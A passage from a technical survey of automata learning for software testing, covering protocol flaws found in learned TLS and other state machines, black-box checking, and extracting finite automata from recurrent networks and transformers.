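RSA BSAFE for C took so long because it doesn't close the connection at the end of the protocol, which makes the shortcut useless. RSA BSAFE for Java has the simplest model, with one path to the exchange of application data. De Ruiter and Poll treat it as an example of a correct TLS state machine.

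Inspecting the learned state machines revealed new security flaws in three of the nine TLS implementations tested. In GnuTLS 3.3.8, a heartbeat during the handshake leads to a parallel set of states, where the handshake seems to continue normally but fails at the Finished message. The heartbeat had erased the server's record of the handshake, so the final hash no longer protected the earlier messages. In Java's TLS library, a second path leads to application data without the client switching to encryption, so the server accepts unencrypted data on a supposedly secure connection. In OpenSSL 1.0.1j, an extra message after the handshake makes the server use the same keys in both directions.

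All three flaws involve valid message types at unexpected points. Like the card reader's flaw, they would therefore not show up in ordinary use.

### TCP, SSH, DTLS and Bluetooth

For TCP, Paul Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues combined learning with *model checking*, in which a program examines every possible run of a model. They learned separate models of clients and servers from Linux, Windows and FreeBSD, then used a model checker to check what could happen when, for example, a Linux client connects to a Windows server. They found several departures from the TCP standard. For instance, when asked to close a connection, a Windows 8 client could abort it in situations where it should have closed it normally.

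Models of other protocols vary widely in size. In *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) collected models from earlier studies and added some of their own. Three learned models of SSH implementations have between 17 and 66 states. Eight models of Bluetooth Low Energy, which connects devices such as headphones and car keys, have seven inputs and between 2 and 16 states. They include the car access system of a Tesla Model 3. Another six Bluetooth models have 32 inputs but only 5 to 8 states.

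For DTLS, Maehren and colleagues list one study with 13 learned models and a later one, which also covered SSH, with 33. Both used up to 17 input symbols. The later study searched for faults automatically by comparing each model with a catalogue of known bug patterns, written as small automata. This works well for known faults, but searching for unknown ones with the same technique could take over 24 hours per model, with no guarantee of finding them all.

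Maehren and colleagues used up to 60 symbols in their study of TLS on the Internet. Starting with so many would have risked learning nothing, so they first scanned each server for supported features and removed the irrelevant symbols. They began with the messages needed for a normal handshake, then added optional messages, attack patterns and unusual inputs in stages. Reusing stored answers from earlier stages helped limit the number of connections to each server.

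The study obtained 1,304 models from 7,337 domains. On two domains, the server's reaction to malformed encrypted messages can leak information about the messages' content. On another 11, an attacker could bypass the check that nobody has altered the handshake, which had also failed in GnuTLS. A model can show the first kind of fault only if the alphabet includes malformed encrypted messages, and most earlier alphabets for TLS did not include them.

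### From a path in the model to a fault in the program

A suspicious path in a learned model is only a prediction, because the learner may have tested its transitions separately without ever running the whole sequence. The experimenter therefore has to run the sequence on the real system. If the system responds as the model predicts, the unexpected behaviour is real, even if other parts of the model are wrong. If it responds differently, the sequence is a counterexample to the model. Peled and colleagues apply the same check to intermediate hypotheses in black-box checking.

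Maehren and colleagues automated this step because they couldn't inspect the servers' code. If a model predicted an unexpected reply, their software sent the server the sequence that should produce it. If two sequences unexpectedly led to the same state in the model, one query wasn't enough, because the server would have to respond identically to anything sent after either sequence. The software therefore sent further random sequences after both and checked whether the server behaved the same way.

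Finding the cause usually takes more work. De Ruiter and Poll read the GnuTLS code to find out why a heartbeat made the handshake fail, and found that it made GnuTLS erase its record of the handshake messages. When they changed their mapper to erase its own record at the same moment, the handshake succeeded. The model had shown a dead end where there was a security flaw, though exploiting the flaw in practice would have been difficult because both sides had to erase their records at the same time.

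Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault, and the TLS specification contains no complete state machine to compare with. De Ruiter and Poll inspected the diagrams by eye, looking for extra paths to application data, then for unnecessary states and odd error messages. They also found strange but apparently harmless behaviour, such as additional paths in mbed TLS that arose because a client could send an empty data message before the real one. Maehren and colleagues' software starts from the normal handshake and looks for paths that leave it without ending the session, especially those that later return to it.

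Learning can also help check a repair. The GnuTLS developers fixed their flaw in version 3.3.9, and the parallel states no longer appear in the model of version 3.3.12. Oracle repaired the Java library in January 2015, and the new model no longer contains the second path to application data. Both Java models have nine states, so comparing state counts would not have shown the repair.

Replaying the old sequence is enough to show that it no longer works. Learning the new version also tests many other sequences, so it may reveal that a repair blocks one route to a fault but leaves another open. The model of GnuTLS 3.3.12 has seven states, so tests for two extra states cover machines with at most nine, fewer than the 12 of the faulty version. But each parallel state in the faulty version was one heartbeat message away from a normal state. Suites that are k-A-complete cover this kind of fault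 even with k = 1, so the tests would probably have detected it if it had still been there.

### Identifying software by its behaviour

The nine implementations De Ruiter and Poll studied all produced different models. A model can therefore serve as a *fingerprint* that shows what software a server is running and whether that software has known flaws. Both attackers and defenders can use this information. Janssen's *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning* (2021) extended the idea to more than 200 versions of two major TLS implementations.

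Once the models are available, identifying a system takes only a few tests. Suppose server A accepts two hello messages in a row, while server B returns an error at the second. If an unknown system must be one of the two, sending it two hello messages is enough to identify it.

The test can misidentify a system that is neither A nor B. Kruger and colleagues give the example of a third server, C, which behaves differently after a key exchange but, like B, rejects a second hello, so the test "hello, hello" would identify it as B. The sequence "hello, key exchange, hello, hello" separates all three, but a tester who knows only A and B has no reason to choose it.

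To measure how often this happens, Kruger and colleagues used 596 TLS implementations that share 22 different models. Because implementations share models, a fingerprint can sometimes identify only a group with the same behaviour, not an exact version. When the researchers removed one model from the reference set, the usual method wrongly identified 4.5 per cent of the implementations. When they removed half of the models, 45.9 per cent of the matches were wrong, and the method reported "no match" for only 2.2 per cent of the implementations.

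Learning a new model for each implementation avoids this dependence on a reference set, but it was also unreliable. The L# algorithm produced wrong models for 75.9 per cent of the implementations with about 2.6 million interactions, and for 32.6 per cent with more thorough testing that used 14.3 million. The models were wrong because conformance testing missed counterexamples.

The paper's method, INFERNAL, combines the two approaches. It first uses a fingerprint to find the most likely match among the known models, then runs conformance tests on the system to check that match. If there is no match or the tests show a difference, it learns a new model, using the known ones as a guide, and adds it to the collection. Starting with 11 of the 22 models, INFERNAL misidentified 0.7 per cent of the implementations and needed 3.5 million interactions. In the same experiment, learning from scratch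 had an error rate of 32.9 per cent and needed 14.2 million interactions.

INFERNAL still depends on its conformance tests, because it will accept a wrong match if the tests miss a difference. It can't misidentify a system if the collection contains a correct model for every system, but a tester can't know in advance whether the collection is complete. The 22 reference models in the experiment also came from automata learning, so a model counted as correct if it agreed with one learned earlier.

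### Useful models and correct models

Confirming a flaw found in a learned model of TLS software shows that one path through the model is right, not that the whole model is. A model of Java's library could correctly include the unencrypted path and still be wrong about a dozen other transitions. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, because researchers could confirm only the ones that appeared in them.

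*Learned models of bank card protocols*, the Radboud University page that publishes the models, similarly cautions that they "might be incorrect" but notes that some had already revealed reproducible bugs. The page lists nine states for the Visa card, whereas the largest models reported by Aarts and colleagues have eight.

There is some evidence that the models were accurate. De Ruiter and Poll's tests show that each final TLS model is either correct for its alphabet or has at least three fewer states than the real system, provided the mapper and time limits worked properly. Wherever they learned both TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.2 for the same server, the two models were identical, which makes random errors less likely, though the same method could miss the same state both times. Kruger and colleagues' error rates show that even small TLS models of 6 to 14 states can easily be wrong when the tests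 are less thorough.

A correct model can also miss faults that lie outside its alphabet. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (*A Messy State of the Union*, 2015) tested TLS implementations at about the same time as de Ruiter and Poll. They wrote a reference state machine by hand and derived test sequences from it. Both teams found the flaw in Java's library, but their other results differed, partly because their testing tools supported different features. De Ruiter and Poll could send heartbeats, which exposed the flaw in GnuTLS. Beurdouche and colleagues could test older, weakened encryption methods that de Ruiter and Poll's mapper didn't support.

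De Ruiter and Poll removed the heartbeat message from the alphabet for OpenSSL because it would have made the model infinite. OpenSSL stored heartbeats that arrived during the handshake and answered them afterwards, so each additional heartbeat created a new state. Without heartbeats in the alphabet, the learned models can't show whether one causes a fault in OpenSSL. Including them would still not have exposed Heartbleed, the best-known flaw in OpenSSL's heartbeat code, because that flaw concerned the contents of a heartbeat message and the learner could choose only when to send one.

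## Learning-based testing and black-box checking

De Ruiter and Poll tried to learn each TLS implementation completely before they looked for flaws in its model. Someone who mainly wants to find faults can start much earlier, because a hypothesis that is wrong about most of the system may already contain the path to a fault.

Peled and colleagues built their 1999 proposal on this idea. They wanted to let users run acceptance tests on a system whose design the users couldn't see. In one of their examples, a tester can check a feature of a telephone switch, such as call waiting, without a model of the whole switch. In the simplest case, the requirement is that a certain error message never appears. A tester who sees that message during the first few queries has no reason to finish the model.

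### From a hypothesis to a confirmed fault

*Black-box checking* needs a specification, a set of requirements on the system's sequences of inputs and outputs. The specification can be much smaller than the system. For example, an automaton with two states can express that a device may reply only after a request. The procedure has four steps:

1. The learner asks membership queries and proposes a hypothesis.
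2. A model checker searches the hypothesis for a run that the specification forbids.
3. If there is such a run, the tester replays its inputs on the real system. If the outputs match the prediction, the system violates the specification and the tester reports a fault. If they don't match, the run is a counterexample, and the learner uses it to refine the hypothesis.
4. If the hypothesis satisfies the specification, conformance testing looks for a counterexample in the usual way. If it finds none, the procedure ends without a fault to report.

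The flawed card reader, for example, has to meet two requirements. It must acknowledge the OK button while a transaction is on the display, and it must refuse a request for a cryptogram that comes directly after the transaction appears. Suppose the learner has so far told states apart only by their response to "display data". The device answers this input with an error both before the customer enters a PIN and while it waits for confirmation, so the learner treats these two situations as one state and proposes a two-state hypothesis.

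This hypothesis satisfies the second requirement, although the device does not. The hypothesis violates the first requirement because it predicts a timeout after "enter PIN, display data, press OK". The device returns "OK" instead, so the predicted violation is false. From this counterexample, the learner infers that waiting for confirmation is a separate state. It then tries every input in that state, and the device returns a cryptogram when the learner requests one. The next hypothesis contains this real flaw, which the model checker finds and a replay confirms.

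Pellen and colleagues add a *runtime monitor* to this procedure. It checks every response against the specification during learning and testing, so in the example it would report the flaw as soon as the device returned the cryptogram. They also point out that most applications since 1999 have run the model checker only on the final hypothesis, which loses the main advantage of the original proposal.

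### Why a replay settles the matter

As with the TLS flaws, a violation that the tester has replayed is real however the tester found the inputs, even if the rest of the hypothesis is wrong. But the tester will report a false fault if the mapper mistranslates a message or if the specification requires behaviour that nobody wants.

This argument works for *safety properties*, which a system violates in a finite number of steps. Other properties require that something eventually happen, such as a reply to every request, and only an infinite run can violate them. For these, the model checker returns a short sequence followed by a loop in which the reply never comes, and the tester can repeat the loop only a limited number of times.

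Peled and colleagues show that if the real system follows the predicted loop r times, it has either returned to an earlier state or passed through more than r different states. If it has returned to an earlier state, it can continue forever, so the fault is real. The tester can rule out the possibility of more than r states only with a known limit on the number of states. Pellen and colleagues restricted their evaluation to safety properties because they considered such a limit hard to justify.

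### What a clean result depends on

Finding no faults proves that the system satisfies the specification only if the last tests were complete for machines with up to N states and the system has no more than N states. Conformance testing depends on the same assumption about the system's size.

The ten-key lock shows why a specification may not shorten these tests. Suppose the requirement is that the lock never opens. The one-state hypothesis satisfies it, so the model checker finds no violation to try on the lock, and conformance testing still has to find one code in a million. Peled and colleagues used locks of this kind to prove that any deterministic method of black-box checking can take time exponential in N. A specification speeds up the search only when the hypothesis already contains a violation that the tester can try, whether or not the real system has it too.

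Their own algorithm first assumes that the system has as many states as the hypothesis, then raises that number one at a time up to N. If the system has s states and contains a fault, the exponential part of the running time is pˢ, regardless of N. If the system has no fault, the last tests add time that grows with p^(N − s + 1). Setting N too high therefore increases the running time mainly for correct systems.

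Peled and colleagues call the locks pathological and prove that for almost all randomly generated machines, polynomial time is enough to find a fault if there is one. However, programmers don't generate software at random, and they sometimes build locks deliberately, as when they write a password check.

### Meinke's learning-based testing

Karl Meinke's group at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, developed a closely related method called *learning-based testing*. Meinke (2015) also calls it "model based testing without a model" in *LBT for Procedural and Reactive Systems*. Users of the group's tool, LBTest, write requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to Boolean logic. The model checker turns each predicted violation into a test. According to KTH, the tool reaches its verdicts by comparing predicted and observed outputs, as in black-box checking.

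The two methods differ in how they check a hypothesis that satisfies the specification. Peled and colleagues use the W-method up to a limit on the number of states, so their procedure can end with a proof that the system is correct. LBTest checks equivalence with random inputs, which provides only a statistical guarantee. Meinke presents this method mainly as a way to generate useful tests, a process that a developer can stop at any time.

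Learning-based testing needs a learner that produces hypotheses early and often, because the model checker can't generate a test without a hypothesis. L* has to complete its table before producing each one. Czerny (2014), in *Learning-based software testing*, added a version of L* for Mealy machines to LBTest and tried it on a cruise controller and a brake-by-wire system. This learner produced hypotheses so rarely that Czerny judged it inefficient for learning-based testing. Meinke's group instead designed incremental learners, which produce a series of partial models. In an elevator example that Pellen and colleagues cite, LBTest's approach found each fault in 0.003 to 7 per cent of the time needed to learn the full model.

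In another part of the same course, Meinke (2015) lists the absence of false positives and false negatives due to wrong or outdated models among the advantages. The claim about false positives is justified, because the tool runs each predicted violation on the system. The claim about false negatives holds only in comparison with an outdated handwritten model. A learned hypothesis can also be wrong, like the two-state hypothesis for the card reader, which hides a real fault.

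### Seventy-seven systems and 310 violations

Until 2026, only isolated results, like the one for the elevator, supported the claim that checking every hypothesis saves time. Pellen and colleagues tested the claim on 77 models of protocol implementations and industrial controllers, which violated their requirements in 310 cases. They used L# as the learner and Hybrid-ADS for conformance testing, and ran each experiment with 50 random seeds. For comparison, they also learned each model as far as possible with the same tools and checked only the final hypothesis.

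The last two columns of the table give the number of queries black-box checking needed to find a violation, as a percentage of the number needed to learn the full model first. The controllers come from the RERS 2019 challenge and are based on software from ASML, a manufacturer of chip-making machines.

| Systems | Models | Mean number of states | Violations | Mean % of queries | Highest % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
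| Bluetooth Low Energy | 8 | 7.6 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| SSH, older versions | 3 | 42 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SSH, newer versions | 3 | 33.7 | 11 | 3 | 12 |
| DTLS clients | 16 | 84.6 | 66 | 2 | 19 |
| DTLS servers | 17 | 90.7 | 44 | 5 | 53 |
| RERS controllers | 30 | 432.7 | 182 | 3 | 7 |

The average over all violations was 3 per cent. It covers only 118 of the 310 models, because the others were too large to learn in full or black-box checking found no fault in them. For the 118, learning the full model took an average of 251,733 queries, while black-box checking took 4,047.

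Black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations in at least one of the 50 runs, including many in systems that the learner couldn't model completely. A single run found 278 on average. All the missed violations were in the RERS controllers, so a typical run found about 150 of their 182 violations, or 82 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 96 per cent for these controllers appears to combine all 50 runs.

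The hypotheses that exposed the faults had an average of 17 states, compared with 210 in the real systems. One RERS controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it violates 5 of its 17 requirements. Checking the hypotheses took 9 per cent of the computing time on average.

The runtime monitor contributed less. Black-box checking found the same 304 violations without it. With the monitor, finding a violation took on average 79 per cent of the queries needed without it, when the percentage is calculated for each violation and then averaged. But the mean number of queries fell only to 98 per cent of its value without the monitor, because the monitor made little difference to the searches that needed the most queries.

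The savings also largely disappear when a requirement holds. Pellen and colleagues compared how many queries both methods needed to finish on 43 systems that satisfied at least one of their requirements. Black-box checking needed 92 per cent as many on average, and in one case 117 per cent. It finds faults sooner but is little help to someone who wants assurance that a requirement holds.

### Why not test against the specification directly?

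A tester who has a specification could skip the learning and derive tests directly from the specification. Pellen and colleagues compared this kind of model-based testing with black-box checking on 48 of the violations. The program they used chooses inputs at random but keeps a record of the sequences it has tried. It could run ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. It found 32 of the violations in at least one of 50 runs, but only 17 in every run. Black-box checking found all 48 every time.

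The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the 48 violations were chosen from those that black-box checking had found with moderate effort. This excluded any fault that was easy for random testing to find but hard for black-box checking. The 32 violations that both methods found are more informative. Model-based testing needed an average of 127,137 inputs and black-box checking 1,212, and black-box checking needed fewer for every violation. However, model-based testing often needed fewer tests to find faults close to the start, since it tried longer sequences in each test.

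Pellen and colleagues attribute the difference to how little information a specification contains. A requirement may define the reply to a request but omit the steps that must happen before the system will reply. A test derived from that requirement sends the request immediately, so it never reaches a state where the system replies. A hypothesis, by contrast, records how to reach the states the learner has already found.

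Complete test suites have the same problem. They start from the specification's states, and some of the systems have up to 200 inputs, which limits k to 2. Pellen and colleagues suspect that many of the faulty states lie more than two inputs beyond any sequence taken from the specification, but they have not yet tested this.

### What the simulations leave out

Pellen and colleagues ran all these experiments on simulations of real systems. Each simulation followed one of the 77 models that earlier studies had learned from those systems. Using simulations reduced the computing time from an estimated several decades to six days and removed the network delays and inconsistent replies that complicate learning in practice.

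The DTLS servers were simulated from learned models, so no method could find a fault that the original learners had missed. The 304 out of 310 is therefore weak evidence of the proportion of a real server's faults that black-box checking would find. The RERS controllers avoid this problem because their code was generated from state machines and the learned models could be proved correct. But a program generated their requirements by mining for properties, and engineers might have written different ones. These requirements account for 182 of the 310 violations.

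The 3 per cent is a cautious estimate because it leaves out the tests of the final hypothesis, as benchmarks usually do. In practice, a user who learned the full model first would have to run those tests before looking for faults, whereas black-box checking would usually have found the fault already. For a system without faults, both methods need the final tests, so the total effort they require would be even closer.

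### Two versions of a component at Philips

Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager couldn't use black-box checking in *Refactoring of Legacy Software using Model Learning and Equivalence Checking* because their system had no formal specification. Philips was replacing the hardware that starts and stops an X-ray system for interventional radiology, and the new hardware needed a new version of a control program. The old version tracked its state with global flags scattered through the code, which made it almost impossible to maintain. Both versions would remain in use, so they had to behave identically.

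The team learned a model of each version with LearnLib and compared the two models with an equivalence checker. Both models were explicit, so this comparison covered every input sequence. When the checker found a sequence on which the models differed, a program replayed it on both versions. If a version didn't behave like its model, the model was wrong and the learner refined it. If both versions matched their models, the versions really differed, and the developers had to decide which one to change.

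| Round | Inputs | Old version | New version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 states, 9 h | 3 states, 21 min | fault in the new version |
| 2 | 9 | 8 states (same model) | 7 states, 2 h 16 min | fault in the old version |
| 3 | 9 | 7 states, 1 h 9 min | 7 states (same model) | equivalent |
| 4 | 12 | 9 states, 2 h 48 min | 9 states, 3 h 30 min | equivalent |

In the first round, the new version treated an ordinary shutdown and two service commands as the same event, which the existing unit tests had not revealed. The second difference took five inputs to reach: switch the system on, change to the profile that developers use for testing, restart the control program, stop the application and press the off button. The old version ignored the button. Its log showed that it was still marked as stopping because it had never reset a flag after the previous command.

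Learning such small models took hours because the team had to wait 10 seconds after each input for Windows services to change state. The models were also so simple that testing never found an error in the first hypothesis from L*, which left no intermediate hypotheses to check.

The final agreement shows only that the two models are equivalent. The programs could still differ in ways that neither learner found. The comparison would also miss any mistake that the developers had carried over from the old version to the new one.

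Philips used the same approach when it moved state machines from one development tool to another. Automata Wiki's *From Rhapsody to Dezyne* reports two errors in the new models. *Pitfalls in applying model learning to industrial legacy software*, which covers other components at Philips Healthcare, describes the technique as promising in theory but tricky to apply in practice.

### When nobody has written a specification

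Radboud University's *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing* suggests using a learned model as the specification for a rewritten program. This is convenient, but it makes every fault in the old program a requirement for the new one. At Philips, the old program ignored the off button, so the new version would have had to ignore it too. Schuts and colleagues avoided this by referring each difference between the two versions to the developers.

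Sometimes engineers have a model that no longer matches the program. *Adaptive Model Checking*, a follow-up to black-box checking by Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, describes how to start from the inaccurate model and correct it wherever the system behaves differently. The engineers still need a property to check, but some properties apply to almost any system. Peled and colleagues give the example of deadlock, a state in which the system accepts no further input. An engineer can recognize deadlock as a fault in a telephone switch without knowing what the switch is for.

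For other requirements, someone has to turn a written standard into formal rules. Pellen and colleagues propose using large language models for this but haven't tried it. A replay would not catch a mistake in the translation, because it confirms only that the system breaks the formal rule.

Even without any requirements, learning can show where a model and a program disagree. The survey *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025) applies the term learning-based testing to methods that choose tests likely to contradict the model inferred so far. If a test does contradict the model, the model is wrong, but the program may be working as its developers intended. Someone has to look at the output and decide whether it is. Schuts and colleagues found it was already hard to compare diagrams by eye once the models had more than five states.

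## Neural networks as the system being learned

A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new *hidden state*, a list of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the symbol. In a classifier, a further component turns the hidden state into a decision, such as accept or reject. A DFA works the same way, except that it has a finite set of states, while an RNN's hidden state is a point in a space with dozens or thousands of dimensions.

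Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained RNN as the teacher for L*. As far as they knew, nobody had applied this kind of learning to a given network before.

### What changes when a network answers the queries

Membership queries are easy to run on a neural network, because a program can reset the network by restoring its initial hidden state and send an input by feeding it one symbol. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) sketches an interface for AALpy that does this in about 20 lines of code. Networks trained on formal languages don't need a mapper that groups messages, because their inputs and outputs are already separate symbols. The network also gives the same answer every time, so the learner doesn't have to handle problems such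 as late replies or blocked bank cards.

However, even a network trained on a simple language may behave in a way no finite automaton can reproduce. The search for counterexamples may then never end, so Muškardin stops it after a maximum number of rounds or states and accepts an approximation. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud point out in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that the equivalence of an RNN and a DFA is undecidable in general, so no program can answer every such equivalence query.

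In most experiments, researchers label random sequences by whether they belong to a known language, train a network on them and then extract a DFA from the network. The DFA should match the network, including its mistakes, rather than the training language. If the hypothesis matches the training language, any further counterexample is a sequence that the network misclassifies. The literature calls such sequences *adversarial inputs*, although here nobody designed them to fool the network.

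### Comparing the hypothesis with the hidden states

Researchers were extracting automata from RNNs around 1990 by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state of the automaton. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles proposed dividing each dimension into equal intervals. When Weiss and colleagues tried this with two intervals per dimension, their smallest networks had 2⁵⁰ possible regions. The method couldn't produce a complete DFA in 1,000 seconds, and the partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states. Other researchers grouped the hidden states with a clustering algorithm, but they had to choose the number of clusters in advance. Neither method could detect during extraction that its regions were too coarse.

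Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and divide it only when necessary. At each equivalence query, they have two models of the network, the hypothesis from L* and the partition. In the partition, each region counts as a state, and the first hidden state found there determines its output and transitions. If the two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the program runs the network to find out which.

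Suppose a network accepts a sequence of a's and b's if the number of a's is a multiple of three. L* first proposes a two-state hypothesis that accepts only sequences without any a. The equivalence check then works as follows:

1. The program starts with the hidden state before any input. It pairs the only region with the start state of the hypothesis.
2. It feeds the network an a. The new hidden state is in the same region, but the hypothesis has moved to its other state, so one region is now paired with two different states.
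3. The program looks for a suffix on which these two states give different answers. Here the empty suffix is enough, because one state accepts and the other rejects. The network accepts the empty sequence and rejects a, as the hypothesis predicts. The partition is therefore wrong, so the program splits the region and starts again.
4. Suppose the split gives the hidden states after a and aa separate regions. The program goes on to aaa, whose hidden state falls in the same region as the start. According to the hypothesis, the sequences ε and aaa lead to different states, and the network should reject aaa. The network accepts both, so this time the hypothesis is wrong, and the program returns aaa to L* as a counterexample.

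The program also compares the network's decision with the hypothesis's decision at every hidden state it explores. If they differ, it has found a counterexample, even without a conflict between regions.

The check can miss a mistake if a region is too large. Suppose the split in step 3 had left the hidden states after a and aa in the same region. The program continues only from the first hidden state it finds in each region, so it would try aa and ab but never aaa. It would find no conflict and accept the two-state hypothesis.

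To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer than the later ones. They cut the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, creating up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds only one region and uses a *support vector machine*, a standard classifier that draws a boundary with as much space as possible on either side. They also give the program one accepted and one rejected sequence to check against every hypothesis, so that it doesn't stop at a DFA with a single state.

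The hidden states only influence which sequences the program tries. Before the program returns a counterexample, it confirms on the network that the hypothesis is wrong. But the hypothesis and the partition can agree and both be wrong, and Weiss and colleagues leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work.

### Small languages and nested parentheses

Weiss and colleagues first tried the method on the Tomita grammars, seven common benchmark languages of zeros and ones that need DFAs with at most five states. The program recovered each training language in under two seconds. It then recovered 36 of 54 randomly generated languages exactly, with a limit of 30 seconds each. In one of the other cases, it accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly. Overly large regions can cause this kind of error.

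A harder test used sequences of letters and parentheses. The network should accept a sequence if every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. No DFA can recognise this language, because it would have to count nesting to any depth, so an extracted DFA can be correct only up to some depth.

The researchers trained two networks on about 44,600 sequences each, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. One network was a GRU and the other an LSTM, two common types of RNN, and both classified all their training sequences correctly. The researchers then ran L* for 400 seconds on each network, once with the hidden-state search and once with random tests of up to 1,000 sequences per length. The table gives the fidelity of the extracted DFAs on the training sequences and the depth to which they handled nesting correctly:

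| Network | Fidelity with hidden-state search (%) | Fidelity with random tests (%) | Depth with hidden-state search | Depth with random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98 | 87.12 | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98 | 94.19 | 8 | 3 |

Random tests did badly because random sequences rarely contain correctly nested parentheses. With 28 symbols, the chance that a random sequence of six is "((()))" is about one in 482 million. For the GRU, random testing found a first counterexample in 0.4 seconds and another after 32.6 seconds, then no more. The hidden-state search typically found a counterexample every few seconds, and each one let L* handle one more level of nesting.

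This pattern broke near the end of the GRU's extraction, when the search returned an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. The network therefore had not learned the intended language, despite its perfect score on the training sequences.

### An e-mail classifier with a perfect test score

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognise simple e-mail addresses. It classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences correctly. Within five seconds, the hidden-state search found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search later found other misclassified strings, including "5x.nem". In 400 seconds, random testing found no counterexamples apart from the one the researchers had supplied.

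The extraction itself failed. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training sequences was close to chance. The program was still working on the next hypothesis when it reached the 400-second limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small DFA.

As in black-box checking, the confirmed mistakes are real even though the model is useless. Weiss and colleagues report often finding simple mistakes in networks with perfect scores on large test sets. For these test sets, they generated valid addresses with a program and made most of the invalid ones by applying up to nine small changes to valid ones. That is probably why the test sets missed mistakes that a learner finds, since a learner also tries sequences that look nothing like an address.

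### Testing from outside the network

Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine also published an extraction method in 2018, but theirs uses only the network's outputs. As Muškardin describes it, the method draws random sequences from a fixed distribution and uses the PAC formula to decide how many to test. It can also limit the work of L*, so extraction ends even if the network has no finite model.

Muškardin and three colleagues thought that these tests left useful information in the hypothesis unused. In work published in 2022, they replaced the tests with model-guided ones that start from known states, generated mainly with the randomised W-method.

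Muškardin's thesis compares the three approaches on the Tomita grammars. Each network had two layers of 50 units and had classified all its training and validation sequences correctly. The extraction could take up to 500 seconds. The table shows the number of states in the smallest DFA for the training language and in the models extracted with each approach:

| Grammar | Training language | Hidden-state search | PAC sampling | Model-guided tests |
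|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

A model learned by L* never has more states than the system, so any model smaller than the largest in its row must be wrong. For six of the seven networks, the model-guided tests found behaviour that both other approaches had missed. On grammar 7, the hidden-state search stopped at two states, too few to represent even the training language.

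For grammars 1 to 3, the hidden-state search returned models that matched the training languages. An analyst would have concluded that the networks had learned these languages perfectly, but they misclassified some sequences. In the earlier work, Weiss and colleagues recovered 36 of 54 languages exactly, which showed that the extracted DFAs matched the training languages. Some of those networks may also have made mistakes that the search didn't find.

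Muškardin uses the number of states as a measure of accuracy. This can show that a smaller model is wrong, but a larger model doesn't necessarily predict the network better on ordinary inputs. The 134-state DFA for the e-mail classifier, for example, performed badly despite its size. The thesis also reports only one representative network per grammar, and Muškardin helped develop the method that performed best.

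### How one mistake leads to others

Muškardin traced another extraction for grammar 3 step by step. Both PAC sampling and model-guided testing quickly led to the five-state DFA of the training language. Finding the first sequence that the network misclassified then took 33,929 tests with PAC sampling and 1,428 with model-guided testing.

The difference then grew. PAC sampling needed 20,143 and 30,111 tests for its next two counterexamples and stopped at a model with 46 states. Model-guided testing needed between 4 and 124 tests for each of its next six and reached 431 states. Each mistake adds new states to the hypothesis. Later tests can start from those states, which makes them more likely to find related mistakes.

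The thesis gives ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 for PAC sampling. With these values, the sampler would have stopped after about 6,700 tests in the third round and accepted the five-state model. This run presumably used stricter values, so PAC sampling would have looked worse with the usual ones.

Muškardin used model-guided tests to check models of networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, after the other approaches had accepted those models. PAC sampling had stopped after two counterexamples. The randomised W-method found six more, taking about 166 tests on average to find each one. The PAC guarantee may still have held, because deep nesting is rare in the sampler's distribution.

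Muškardin then designed a test method for this kind of language. Letters don't affect whether parentheses match, so they usually leave the hypothesis in the same state. The new method mostly chooses inputs that lead to a different state, here the parentheses. It needed at most 14 tests to find each counterexample. The improvement depended on some knowledge of the language, but not on knowing which symbols are parentheses.

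The hidden-state search also stopped after two counterexamples in this experiment, although in 2018 it reached a nesting depth of eight on the same kind of language. Muškardin used the original program but trained new networks, and doesn't explain the different result. The search's success may depend heavily on the arrangement of hidden states in a particular network.

### The TAYSIR competition

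In the 2023 TAYSIR competition, participants had to extract simple models from neural networks without being told what the networks had learned. Forty teams registered, and seven submitted solutions. Some of the networks were RNNs, and some were *transformers*, which process the symbols of a sequence together instead of updating a single hidden state after each one. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which used model-guided conformance testing. The program needed no changes for transformers because it used only the networks' inputs and outputs.

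In one part of the competition, 11 networks accepted or rejected sequences. The winning team found models that appeared exact for five of them, with between two and nine states. These results depended on the tests. For one network, an eight-state DFA predicted every output in the competition's test data, but stronger tests led to a ten-state one.

The model of another network had 18 states and an error rate of two in a million sequences on the competition's hidden test data. A stronger equivalence oracle still found many counterexamples to this model, which grew considerably as a result. Muškardin and colleagues think that the network was trained on a language that a finite automaton can recognise but didn't learn it perfectly. The 18-state model is excellent for predicting the network on similar data, but it leaves out behaviour that matters to someone looking for the network's mistakes.

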